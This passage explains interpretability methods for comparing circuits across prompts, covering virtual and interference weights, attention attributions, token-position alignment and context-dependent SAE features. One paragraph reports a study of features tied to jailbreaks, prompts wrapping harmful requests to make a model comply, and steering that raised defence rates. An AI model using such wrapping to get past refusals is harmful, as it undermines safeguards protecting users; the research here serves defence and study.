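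One of the most influential features promoted large answers, especially those above 60, regardless of the starting year. It promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. This lack of dependence on the input follows from the formula, although the researchers found it puzzling. The activation is a single non-negative number that scales the feature's effects on all the answers together, so a feature that promotes 62 on one prompt can't suppress it on another. Another feature was active only for starting years from 06 to 14, and it promoted answers from about 10 to 30. So if the features compare the two years, the comparison must come mostly from which features are active and how strongly.

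### Virtual weights and interference

The virtual weight between two features of a cross-layer transcoder is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and a source feature in layer 3 writes (1, 0) to layer 3 and (0.5, 1) to layer 4. Its decoder vectors add up to (1.5, 1). If a target feature in layer 5 has the encoder vector (0.2, 0.1), the virtual weight between them is 1.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, which doesn't depend on the prompt. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits*, by Dunefsky and colleagues (2024), had already separated transcoder circuits into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't.

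The full set of virtual weights is hard to use as a wiring diagram of the model, with each prompt using some of the connections. Nearly every pair of features in different layers has a virtual weight, and a dictionary of 30 million features has hundreds of trillions of such pairs. Because the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular, even unrelated features end up with connections, which researchers call interference weights. A virtual weight also has no effect, however large it is, if the two features are never active together.

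Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. They also took 1,000 features and checked about 150 million tokens to see which connected pairs were ever active together. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a larger sample might have included the rare texts where those connections matter.

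Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced interference weights in small networks where they knew which connections were useful. One network had to compress 100 made-up features into 20 numbers and recover them, so the only useful connections ran from each feature to itself. When they trained a second network from a different seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights were unrelated. In a more complicated network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary. Comparing seeds in a real model would also require matching features between two dictionaries, and this matching often fails.

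Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference in a trained language model. They rewrote a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the logits promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the output, it made the prediction worse. The direct path from an input token to a logit doesn't involve a dictionary, so a badly trained dictionary can't explain this interference.

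Each weight received two scores. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss would rise without it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. A weight's raw size was an unreliable guide to both scores, though sometimes informative. For example, one feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these weights were quite helpful. The most effective weights in the whole model were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective weights included some harmful ones.

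Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the model's prediction loss by only about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4. Roughly 100 million weights remained, far more than the original transformer has parameters. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights had positive average helpfulness, though the measurements couldn't establish the sign for all of them. Filtering out interference therefore doesn't produce a short list of connections to compare, even for a one-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that a different choice of units would help more than a better filter.

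### Correcting for features that are never active together

One way to reduce interference is to take into account how often two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use two versions of this correction. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is the average strength of the residual-direct path, counted only where the target is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}$$

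The average runs over all tokens in a dataset, $i$ is the source and $j$ the target. Weak activations often have little to do with a feature's usual meaning, so target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

In the following invented example, the source feature has activations of 5, 1, 0 and 0 on a dataset of four tokens, and it connects to four targets.

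| Target | Virtual weight | Target's activations | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 2, 6, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Q | 2.0 | 0, 0, 3, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| S | −3.0 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 0 |

For target P, the source's activations add up to 6 over the tokens where P is active. Dividing by the total of four tokens gives 1.5, and multiplying by 0.4 gives an ERA of 0.6. For TWERA, the products of the two activations are 10 and 6, which average 4 over the four tokens. Dividing this by P's average activation of 2 gives a correction factor of 2, and multiplying by 0.4 gives a TWERA of 0.8.

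Both corrections remove the connection to Q, which has the largest positive weight even though Q is never active at the same time as the source. For the game-name feature, ranking connections by TWERA removed many unrelated ones and kept the most interpretable, such as one to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

The corrections can also change the ranking of connections that aren't interference. R has a smaller virtual weight than P, but its TWERA is almost twice as high because R is active only where the source is strongest. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections with extremely small virtual weights but high TWERA values, so TWERA does much more than remove spurious connections. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also criticizes TWERA for depending on the dataset used to count activations. The connections of one dictionary could rank differently on computer code than on novels. Both corrections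 also leave out attention-direct paths.

Another fault of both corrections is that they give zero to target S in the table, even though its virtual weight of −3.0 may be the reason it is inactive whenever the source is active. A method limited to features that are active together will miss connections through which one feature keeps another inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To find features suppressed in this way, they compared pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented Michael Batkin, and looked at features active on at least one of the two.

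A better score of the same kind may not help much, since Turner and colleagues found that their effectiveness measure gave results quite similar to a version of expected attribution. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method that learns which weights to keep filtered interference better than the alternatives in a toy model like that of Olah and colleagues. The pruned network had a lower loss than the full one, but the toy model had only 128 features.

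Another approach is to train the dictionary to have fewer connections. In *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, a LessWrong post, each feature depends on only a few earlier ones, and the preliminary results are moderately encouraging. A version designed to save memory still needs an ordinary transcoder to determine which features should be active, because the sparse connections aren't enough to do so.

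### A prompt-independent graph for addition

The other way to avoid interference is to study a narrow set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did this with their 10,000 addition prompts. They kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the prompts, which left 2,931 features for the 18-layer model, and computed the virtual weights among them. They could interpret most of the connections by looking at which pairs of numbers activated the source and target features.

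In the resulting graph, features that detect something about one of the numbers being added, for example that it ends in 6, feed "lookup table" features such as "_6 + _9". These feed features for properties of the sum, which promote the answer. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 receive input from "6 + 9" features, "7 + 8" features and others, so the same feature can help compute many sums, with input from different lookup table features.

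The attribution graph for 36 + 59 is a special case of this larger, prompt-independent graph. It contains one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum, and together they produce 95. On 37 + 58, a different lookup feature would probably lead to the same "ends in 5" feature. The larger graph lets a researcher recognise this as a different entry in the same lookup table rather than a new mechanism.

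Restricting the features makes interference less likely but doesn't rule it out, because two features can each be active on ten sums without ever being active on the same one. Addition is also unusually favourable, because most of the calculation happens at the equals sign, where residual-direct paths connect the features. The researchers generally found prompt-independent connections much harder to understand. They had some success with refusals, where a feature for harmful requests received input from features for specific kinds of harm.

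### What frozen attention hides

Because attention is frozen, the graph doesn't show why a head attended to a particular position. For example, it omits the match on "Aunt" that leads the model to repeat "Sally". An edge can therefore shrink from 1.8 to 0.2 between prompts, as in the worked example, without the graph showing why.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap with query-key attributions. If an SAE expresses the stream vectors at the destination (the query side) and at a possible source (the key side) as sums of features, the head's score for that source becomes a sum over pairs of features:

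$$\text{score}(q,k) = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\; v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \ldots$$

Here $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the two stream vectors, $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of a query-side feature and a key-side feature, and $v_i$ and $v_j$ are those features' decoder vectors. The matrix $W_{QK}$ belongs to the head. The remaining terms come from constant offsets and the SAE's reconstruction error. The factor $v_i^{\top} W_{QK} v_j$ doesn't depend on the prompt, so it is a kind of virtual weight for attention, and the two activations scale it on each prompt.

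The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge. With transcoders this is very hard to compute, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path across ten layers has 13 options at each layer (a head or the residual stream), which makes over 100 billion routes even before counting positions. They therefore trained an SAE at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers. The share of an edge that head $h$ carries, called its head loading, is then

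$$a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right)\cdot \text{attention}_h(p_s,p_t)$$

where $O_hV_h$ is the head's fixed copying matrix, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the positions of the source and target. This formula includes the target's activation as well as the source's, so its values aren't comparable with the edges of the earlier method. The change also has a cost. SAE features don't replace the MLPs, so the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only very close to the prompt in question.

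For "Aunt Sally", the method found two steps. At the first "Sally", certain heads attend back to "Aunt" because features for first names on the query side match features for titles on the key side. This marks "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the effect of the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" on where the chosen heads attended, leaving their other effects intact. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

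A second example is more directly relevant to comparing prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The "Yes" traces back to a feature for plausible properties, and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from features at "banana". These inputs vary somewhat between the two prompts, but the differences don't explain why one feature or the other becomes active.

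One set of attention heads carries the edge when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. Interactions between "banana" and "yellow" features raise the attention of the first set and lower that of the second, while interactions between "banana" and "red" features do the opposite. When the researchers replaced a yellow feature with a red one in the input to these heads, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". An edge that adds up the contributions of all heads doesn't show which heads carried it, so a comparison that relies on such edges may miss the step that distinguishes two prompts.

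The same heads also seem to distinguish correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23. The two kinds of prompt share heads but use different features, so a comparison of features alone would count them as different.

Query-key attributions explain a head's scores better than they explain its attention. The scores for different positions compete, so attention to one word can fall because the score of another has risen. The method provides the scores for every position, but someone still has to search them by hand for the important competitor. The researchers also left out the role of word order in the "Aunt Sally" example. Word order could matter if, for example, the text mentioned two aunts and the model had to choose the more recent one.

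### Whether edges predict the effects of interventions

An edge describes the replacement model, and the original model may work differently even when both give the same output. The usual check is to change a feature and see whether later features respond as the graph predicts. In the addition example, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features on 36 + 59. The features for the last digit of the sum stopped activating, those for its size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit, 8, is what one would get from adding 9 to itself. The result matched the prediction less well when they suppressed "ends in 9" instead, because the model answered 91 rather than 92, which would have had the last digit of 6 + 6.

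For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and recorded how the later features changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence value for each pair of features, which sums all the paths between them, both single edges and chains. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Influence has no sign in this calculation, so the correlation measures whether the graph identifies the strong effects, but not whether it correctly predicts their direction.

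The result is less informative for single edges than for chains. With attention frozen, ablating a source removes exactly the vectors that the edge formula multiplies by the target's encoder vector, so the target's score has to change roughly as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge. But if the graph has A activating B and B activating C, C's response to ablating A could have differed from the prediction.

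The replacement model also does worst on longer chains. In another test, the researchers made the same change in the replacement model and the original and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The sizes of the responses diverged more than their directions, possibly because the replacement model keeps the normalisation denominators fixed. Some of the error may also come from the choice of transcoders. Anthropic's researchers report on the Transformer Circuits Thread that another type of replacement, which uses a few active linear transformations instead of features, imitates MLPs more faithfully.

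All these tests kept attention patterns at their original values, so they don't measure how well a graph predicts what happens when those patterns can change. The "Aunt Sally" experiment suggests that the effect of such changes can be large. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between about 3% and 10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating the name, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that, without freezing, later heads make up for the ones that stop attending.

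## The same feature at different token positions

An edge in an attribution graph runs from a feature at one token position to a feature at the same position or a later one. A dictionary applies the same encoder at every position, so a feature that is active at three positions in a prompt becomes three nodes. Someone comparing two prompts has to decide which nodes correspond, and matching them by position number is unreliable.

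### What the nodes of one feature share

Suppose a feature responds to first names, and the prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The feature is active at both mentions of "Jack" and at "Kelly". The three nodes have the same index, encoder vector and decoder vectors, but their activations may have different causes. Attention heads read only from the current position and earlier ones, so the activation at the first "Jack" can depend only on "Then, Jack", while the activation at the second can also depend on the earlier mention of the name.

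The nodes can also affect different things. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trace circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, a transformer that generates images from text. Apart from a scaling factor that is the same at every position, they compute the contribution of feature $i$ at position $p$ to a target $t$ as

$$A_{i,p\to t} = a_i(p)\; g(p)^{\top} d_i$$

Here $a_i(p)$ is the feature's activation at position $p$, and $d_i$ is its decoder vector. The gradient $g(p)$ describes how the target's score would change with what is written to the stream at that position. Only $d_i$ is the same at every position. Suppose the name feature has the decoder vector (1, 0) and an activation of 2 at both the first "Jack" and "Kelly". If the gradient is (0.1, 0.4) at "Jack" and (0.8, 0.3) at "Kelly", the contributions are 0.2 and 1.6. This difference could arise if the heads that copy the answer attend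 to "Kelly" and not to "Jack".

### How much of the context a feature depends on

A feature's position doesn't show where the information that activated it came from. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measure how widely that information is spread over the preceding text. They take a token at which a feature is active and compute how strongly the activation responds to small changes in the embedding (the stored code) of each token up to that point. Dividing each token's influence by the total gives shares $p(t)$ that add up to 1. The feature's nonlocality on that prompt is the entropy of these shares:

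$$H = -\sum_{t} p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

$H$ ranges from 0 bits, when one token has all the influence, to 7 bits, when all 128 tokens in the usual window have equal influence. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored near the bottom of this range. A feature for words that connect relative clauses scored 3.2 bits, equivalent to about 9 equally influential tokens, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0 bits, equivalent to 32. $H$ measures how widely influence is spread across tokens, not how far away those tokens are, so a feature that depended entirely on one token 100 positions back would score 0.

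Each feature's score is an average over some of its strongest activations, typically 32. Average scores rise with depth until about the middle layers and then level off. In Gemma-2-2B, features rank similarly on encyclopedia text, maths problems and Python code, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.92. In Llama-3-8B, the raw correlations average only 0.40 to 0.61, depending on the layer, and measurement noise explains only part of the shortfall. How much context a feature uses may therefore depend on the kind of text, at least in some models.

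A feature like "Robert" is active almost entirely because of the token it is active on, so matching nodes by token makes sense. But an uncertainty feature could be active at the last token of two prompts because of quite different earlier words. Lin and colleagues describe the gradient-based measure of token influence as correlational, and gradients only capture the effect of small changes to the input, so replacing a token with little measured influence could still have a large effect.

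Lin and colleagues also give an example of position misleading a comparison of prompts. An earlier method was meant to find features involved in jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in other text to get a model to comply. It selected the features whose activations on the request differed most between the plain and wrapped versions. When Lin and colleagues reproduced the selection, 21 of the 25 features were active almost only at the first position of the plain request. The same words come later in the wrapped version, so these features are inactive there. They appear to mark the start of the text rather than harmful intent.

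Adding these 21 features to the model's activations still raised its defence rate against one type of wrapped attack from 51% to 91%, while adding the other four did not help. Adding a random direction of the same strength raised the rate to 63%. So the features are useful for controlling the model, but their absence from the wrapped prompt is not evidence that the model failed to recognise the request.

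### Why position numbers don't line up

Even prompts for the same task rarely have the same word at the same position. If every word and punctuation mark is one token, the fourth token is "and" in the prompt about Jack and Kelly, but "Daniel" in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The answer is at position 5 in the first prompt and position 2 in the second. Names that split into several tokens would shift everything after them.

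Researchers handle differences in token position by dropping positions from the graph, by matching positions that play the same role, or by keeping the position numbers and comparing only prompts with an identical layout. The last option is the safest but restricts the study to artificial prompts, such as sums of the form "calc: a+b=", where the equals sign always has the same function.

### What disappears when positions are dropped

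Mazur and colleagues drop positions because they usually want to know which features take part, not where. This matters most in an image model, where each position is a patch of the picture and the same object can appear anywhere. At the resolution they use, there are 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions, and the median graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes. They merge all nodes of the same feature into one and add up the contributions, which makes graphs about 12 times smaller for image targets and 6 times smaller for text targets.

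Each merged node keeps a map of where the feature was active. For the prompt "A red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for a feature representing red contained three location features for "left" and none of the three for "right". When the objects swapped places, the graph contained the three for "right" and none for "left". The maps show that both sets were active on the phrase describing the red object, so they play corresponding roles. A list of merged nodes without the maps would show only that the location features had changed.

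The main danger of adding contributions across positions is that positive and negative ones cancel. Suppose an edge scores +3 at a name and −2.5 at the last token, and a researcher prunes every edge with a score between −1 and 1. The sum is 0.5, so the edge is pruned, although it would have survived at either position alone. The sum is a fair estimate of the effect of changing the edge at both positions together, but a bad test of whether the edge takes part in the computation.

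Adding scores across positions can also overstate an edge's importance. An edge that scores 0.2 at each of ten positions totals 2 and is kept ahead of one that scores 1.5 at a single position and 0 elsewhere.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they ranked edges by the sum of their absolute scores, then ranked them again after letting scores at different positions cancel within each prompt. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. The difference was only 3.9% when they used one method on different subsets of the prompts, so chance explains little of it. To measure overestimation, they compared ranking edges by their total scores with ranking them by their highest score at any single position. The top 1% differed by 17.5%, against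 3.6% by chance.

Mazur and colleagues reduce the risk by merging only after they have built the graph. They start from the target and repeatedly look for the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, up to a limit of 1,000 nodes. If they merged first, they would miss any source whose contributions cancelled. They prune after merging, though, which can still remove such a source. They acknowledge that merging can hide cancellation but don't think it was the main limitation for the targets they studied. They don't support this judgement with a count like that of Haklay and colleagues.

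### A score for every position

Haklay and colleagues build on edge attribution patching, which estimates how much an output measure $M$ would change if a single edge carried its value from a different prompt. For the indirect object task, $M$ is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, and the other prompt has unrelated names. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

$$g(u\to v) = (z_u^{*}-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v M$$

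where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^{*}$ is its output on the other prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of $M$ at the input of $v$. If the output of $u$ would change by (1, −2) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1), the score is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The formula avoids having to run the model again for every edge, but it is only a linear approximation.

When $u$ and $v$ are at the same position, keeping a separate score for each position is easy. Edges between positions take more work because they run inside attention heads. For a head at position $t$ and each position $t'$ that it can read from, Haklay and colleagues compute three scores. For the value edge, they replace the information the head would copy from $t'$ and leave the attention pattern alone. For the key edge, they replace the key at $t'$, which changes how much attention the head gives to $t'$ and so how much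 is left for other positions. For the query edge, they replace the query at $t$, but only where the head compares it with the key at $t'$. To get each score, they recompute the head's output, subtract the original output, and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient of $M$. The key and query scores therefore include the effects of changes in where the head attends, while attribution graphs leave these effects out because they freeze attention.

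They then build the circuit backwards from the logits at the last position. At each step they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into the circuit, along with the node it comes from. Once the circuit reaches the chosen size, they remove any node with no path from the input tokens.

They first tried this on prompts like those in Goodfire's study, such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any number above 41 is right. The other prompt replaces 41 with 01, so almost any number is right. All the prompts come from one template and have the same number of tokens, so the researchers could average the scores at each position. The resulting circuits were about as faithful to the full model as those found without positions, but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction follows from how the circuits are defined, because a circuit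 without positions has to include an edge at every position even if the edge matters at only one.

### Aligning prompts by role

Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of different lengths with a schema, which divides every prompt in a dataset into named spans that occur in the same order. In the year task, "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both belong to the span for the event. Wang and colleagues had already aligned five single-token roles by hand in the indirect object task, including the last token and the two mentions of the subject. A schema extends this to the whole prompt, for example "When | Mary | and | John | went | to the store, | John | gave a drink | to".

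The schema defines an abstract graph with one position per span. An edge's score in this graph is

$$g_S(e)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\;\sum_{e'\in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts and $f_x(e)$ contains all the edges in prompt $x$ that correspond to the abstract edge $e$. For example, an edge within the event span might score 0.4 at "Black" and 0.8 at "Plague", for a total of 1.2, and 1.0 at "war". Its average over the two prompts is 1.1. To test the finished circuit on a prompt, the researchers translate each abstract edge back into all of its real counterparts and ablate everything else. Because the formula adds up signed scores within a span, cancellation can still happen inside a long span such as "gave a drink", and also between prompts.

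Writing a schema takes knowledge of both the task and the model, so Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, do it. The procedure has these steps:

1. The language model sees three groups of five prompts and writes a schema for each group.
2. It combines the three into a single schema after seeing all 15 prompts.
3. It tries to apply this schema to each prompt. A program checks that the spans are in the right order and that every token belongs to exactly one, and reports any errors so that the model can try again.
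4. If the schema fails on 20% of the prompts or more, the process starts over.
5. The language model applies the accepted schema to the full dataset, and the researchers discard the prompts on which it fails.

In a second version, the language model also gets a mask marking the tokens that most affect the studied model's output, according to a gradient-based score. In the year task, the language model put all four digits of the starting year in one span when it had no mask, but gave the first two digits and the last two separate spans when it had one, as in the schema written by people. The split matters because only the last two digits determine which answers are right.

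The quality of the divisions varied between runs. On the indirect object task, one run without the mask produced a valid division for only 48% of prompts. The researchers used the best of three runs for each setting, and in these at least 92% of divisions were valid. A person checking the spans agreed with 82% to 100% of them.

To test whether schemas lead to better circuits, Haklay and colleagues measured how often the top predictions of circuits of many sizes matched the full model's. They used GPT-2 small for the year task and the indirect object task, and Llama-3-8B for the indirect object task and Winobias, which tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide which profession a pronoun refers to. In all four cases, circuits that distinguished between positions became highly faithful at much smaller sizes than circuits that didn't. Schemas written with the mask did about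 as well as human ones, and slightly better for the indirect object task in Llama-3-8B, perhaps because people had designed the human schema around GPT-2 small.

The requirement that spans keep the same order rules out some interesting comparisons. Because attention heads can't attend to later positions, an edge from the indirect object to the first mention of the subject can exist only in ABBA prompts, where the indirect object comes first. The researchers therefore treated ABBA and BABA prompts as separate datasets with separate schemas. Putting both names into one span would allow a combined schema, but it would mix the signals the task depends on. One could still compare the two circuits on edges between roles that keep the same order in both, such as the edge from the second mention of the subject to the last token.

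Using a schema also means assuming that certain parts of two prompts correspond. If the model processes "Black Plague" differently from "war", averaging over the event span will hide the difference. Someone asking whether prompts share a mechanism should check the individual positions within a span before relying on the average.

### Checking positions on prompts with the same layout

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied whether circuits differ between copying prompts made of common tokens and those made of rare tokens. The prompts all have the same layout, so they can be compared position by position without a schema. The researchers found the circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that removes edges one at a time unless removal changes the output too much. Because ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all positions together, it would miss a case in which common and rare tokens use the same edge at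 different positions.

As a check, they scored every edge at every position in five Pythia models, using a version of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over ten steps between two prompts. Between 64% and 74% of the total attribution was at the last position, where the model makes its prediction. The rest was at the four positions before it, with smaller shares at positions closer to the start of the repeated sequence.

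The 17 earlier positions had no attribution, even though the token to copy is among them. The score measures differences between the clean and corrupt prompts, which are identical until the sequence repeats. An attribution map therefore shows where two prompts differ in ways that affect the output, and it can leave out positions the task requires.

Adding up the signed scores over positions cancelled 7% to 13% of the attribution. This figure isn't comparable to the seemingly more severe result of Haklay and colleagues, because it is a share of all attribution, while theirs counts changes among the top-ranked edges. The copying task also leaves less room for cancellation, because only five positions have any attribution.

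Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that two circuits had in common and compared how each edge's attribution was spread over the five positions. The average cosine similarity of these profiles was between 0.981 and 0.995, depending on the model, for circuits found on tokens of similar frequency, and between 0.978 and 0.990 for circuits found on tokens of different frequency. The difference corresponds to moving one or two percentage points of an edge's attribution to another position, and it was statistically significant in every model, with a p-value of about 0.001 or less.

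Common and rare tokens use the shared edges at slightly different positions, but this doesn't show that the model processes them differently. The check measured only attribution. The researchers didn't run ACDC again with a separate decision for each position, which might have produced circuits with different edges at some positions. They also didn't test whether a circuit restricted to the positions used by common tokens still works on rare tokens.

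## Whether a feature means and does the same thing in every context

Two circuits can contain the same feature at corresponding positions without the feature performing the same step in the computation. The feature may be active for unrelated reasons on the two prompts, or it may be active for the same reason but affect the output differently. Both are possible even though the feature's encoder and decoder vectors are fixed.

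### One feature with several triggers

Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it answered "basketball". The graph for this prompt has features for the name "Michael", for the full name and for other celebrities. Some other features respond both to Michael Jordan and to unrelated things, including one that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". The researchers kept such features in the Michael Jordan supernode if they shared something relevant to the prompt with the others. This is reasonable for explaining one prompt, but the "synergy" feature could also appear in the graph for a prompt about a company merger. Comparing the two graphs by feature index would then count it as a shared node.

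Mixed meanings are especially common at weak activations, because a stream vector that points only partly in the encoder vector's direction can still push the score just over the threshold. It therefore helps to compare each activation with the feature's maximum elsewhere. If a feature is at 80% of its maximum on one prompt and 5% on the other, its presence in both graphs is weak evidence of shared content.

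Words with two senses are another source of mixing. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B that responds to "cookies" both in recipes and in text about web browsers. Levinson also trained an SAE with an extra penalty meant to separate such mixtures. A small second SAE learns to rebuild the decoder vectors of the main one, as in the test that broke the Einstein feature into parts. The main SAE then pays a penalty for each feature $i$ whose decoder vector $d_i$ is close to its reconstruction $\hat{d}_i$:

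$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|d_i-\hat{d}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 as the error grows, at a rate set by $\sigma^2$. With this penalty, the SAE learned one feature for edible cookies and two for web cookies.

The split is not completely clean. Levinson matched old features to new ones by correlating the tokens on which they are active. The mixed feature had a correlation of 0.74 with the food feature and 0.88 with one of the web features. If these two new features were never active on the same token, the squares of the correlations could add up to no more than about 1. They add up to about 1.3, so the two features must be active on some of the same tokens.

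These SAEs hadn't finished training, which may explain some of the mixing. But Levinson found similar cases in GPT-2 large, such as a feature for "too" that covers both "too hot" and "me too". Splitting this feature in two didn't make it easier to describe. Levinson had a language model use each feature's description to tell real examples from altered ones, with scores from −1 to 1. The mixed feature scored 0.73, and its two replacements scored 0.68 and 0.17. Over the whole dictionary, the penalty raised the average score only from 0.230 to 0.248 and made the reconstruction somewhat worse.

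### Dependence on context

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tested how much surrounding words affect features in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B by comparing words on their own with the same words in short phrases. A feature automatically labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on "coffee" even in the middle of gibberish. A second feature, for topics related to coffee, was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". A third, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive when "coffee" appeared by itself but active on whatever came after "cup of" or "drank", including poison.

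A feature can depend on context and still have only one meaning. Attention heads can bring information about coffee to the position of "Africa", so the second feature may be responding to the same content each time. Ronge and colleagues consider the drinks feature too sensitive to context to interpret under its current label. But a cup of poison is also something to drink, so the feature may have one consistent trigger that its label describes badly.

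A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" probably has a similar problem. It was also active on the "exposure" of a photograph, and suppressing it made the model avoid the word there too. In layer 29, a feature labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it on a prompt about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". As with the mislabelled addition features, the feature may behave consistently even though its label is misleading.

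Some features are active on almost every token. One that was supposedly about climate change was active on more than 96% of tokens. Unless pruning removed it, this feature would appear in both graphs of nearly every pair and raise the measured overlap without showing that the prompts have anything in common. Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand, so the examples show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

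### Removing one feature in many contexts

Removing an SAE feature always subtracts the same direction from the reconstruction, the feature's decoder vector, scaled by its activation. The effect on the logits can still vary between prompts, because later attention heads, MLPs and normalisation steps respond differently to the change. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this variation using a method they call feature-effect geometry analysis.

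They take a prompt $c$ on which feature $j$ is active at the position of interest. The SAE's activations there are $z^{(c)}$, and its decoder $D$ turns them into a reconstruction. The researchers put the reconstruction into the model in place of the original vector and record the logits. They do the same with a reconstruction that lacks feature $j$, and subtract:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)}=\phi^{(c)}\big(D(z^{(c)}-z_j^{(c)}e_j)\big)-\phi^{(c)}\big(D(z^{(c)})\big)$$

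Here $e_j$ picks out feature $j$, and $\phi^{(c)}$ runs the rest of the model on the prompt and returns the logits. A negative entry in $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ means the feature had been raising the corresponding token's logit.

The baseline is the full reconstruction rather than the original vector because the SAE's reconstruction is imperfect. Suppose the logit of "France" is 10.0 in the ordinary model, 9.2 with the full reconstruction and 8.7 with the feature removed from it. Subtracting 10.0 from 8.7 would give an effect of −1.3, but 0.8 of that drop is due to the SAE's error. Subtracting 9.2 instead gives the feature's own effect, −0.5. Adding the SAE's error back to both reconstructions, with and without the feature, would also cancel it and keep the model closer to its normal state. Hoang and colleagues do this when they remove whole groups of features, but not in this analysis.

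Repeating the measurement on up to 64 prompts gives a cloud of logit changes. The researchers scale each change to length 1, so that only its direction counts, and call the resulting vectors $v_i$. They then test the cloud for a series of shapes, starting with the most specific. To see whether the changes all point the same way, they average the cosine similarity over all pairs of the $n$ changes:

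$$C_{\text{ray}}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k} v_i\cdot v_k$$

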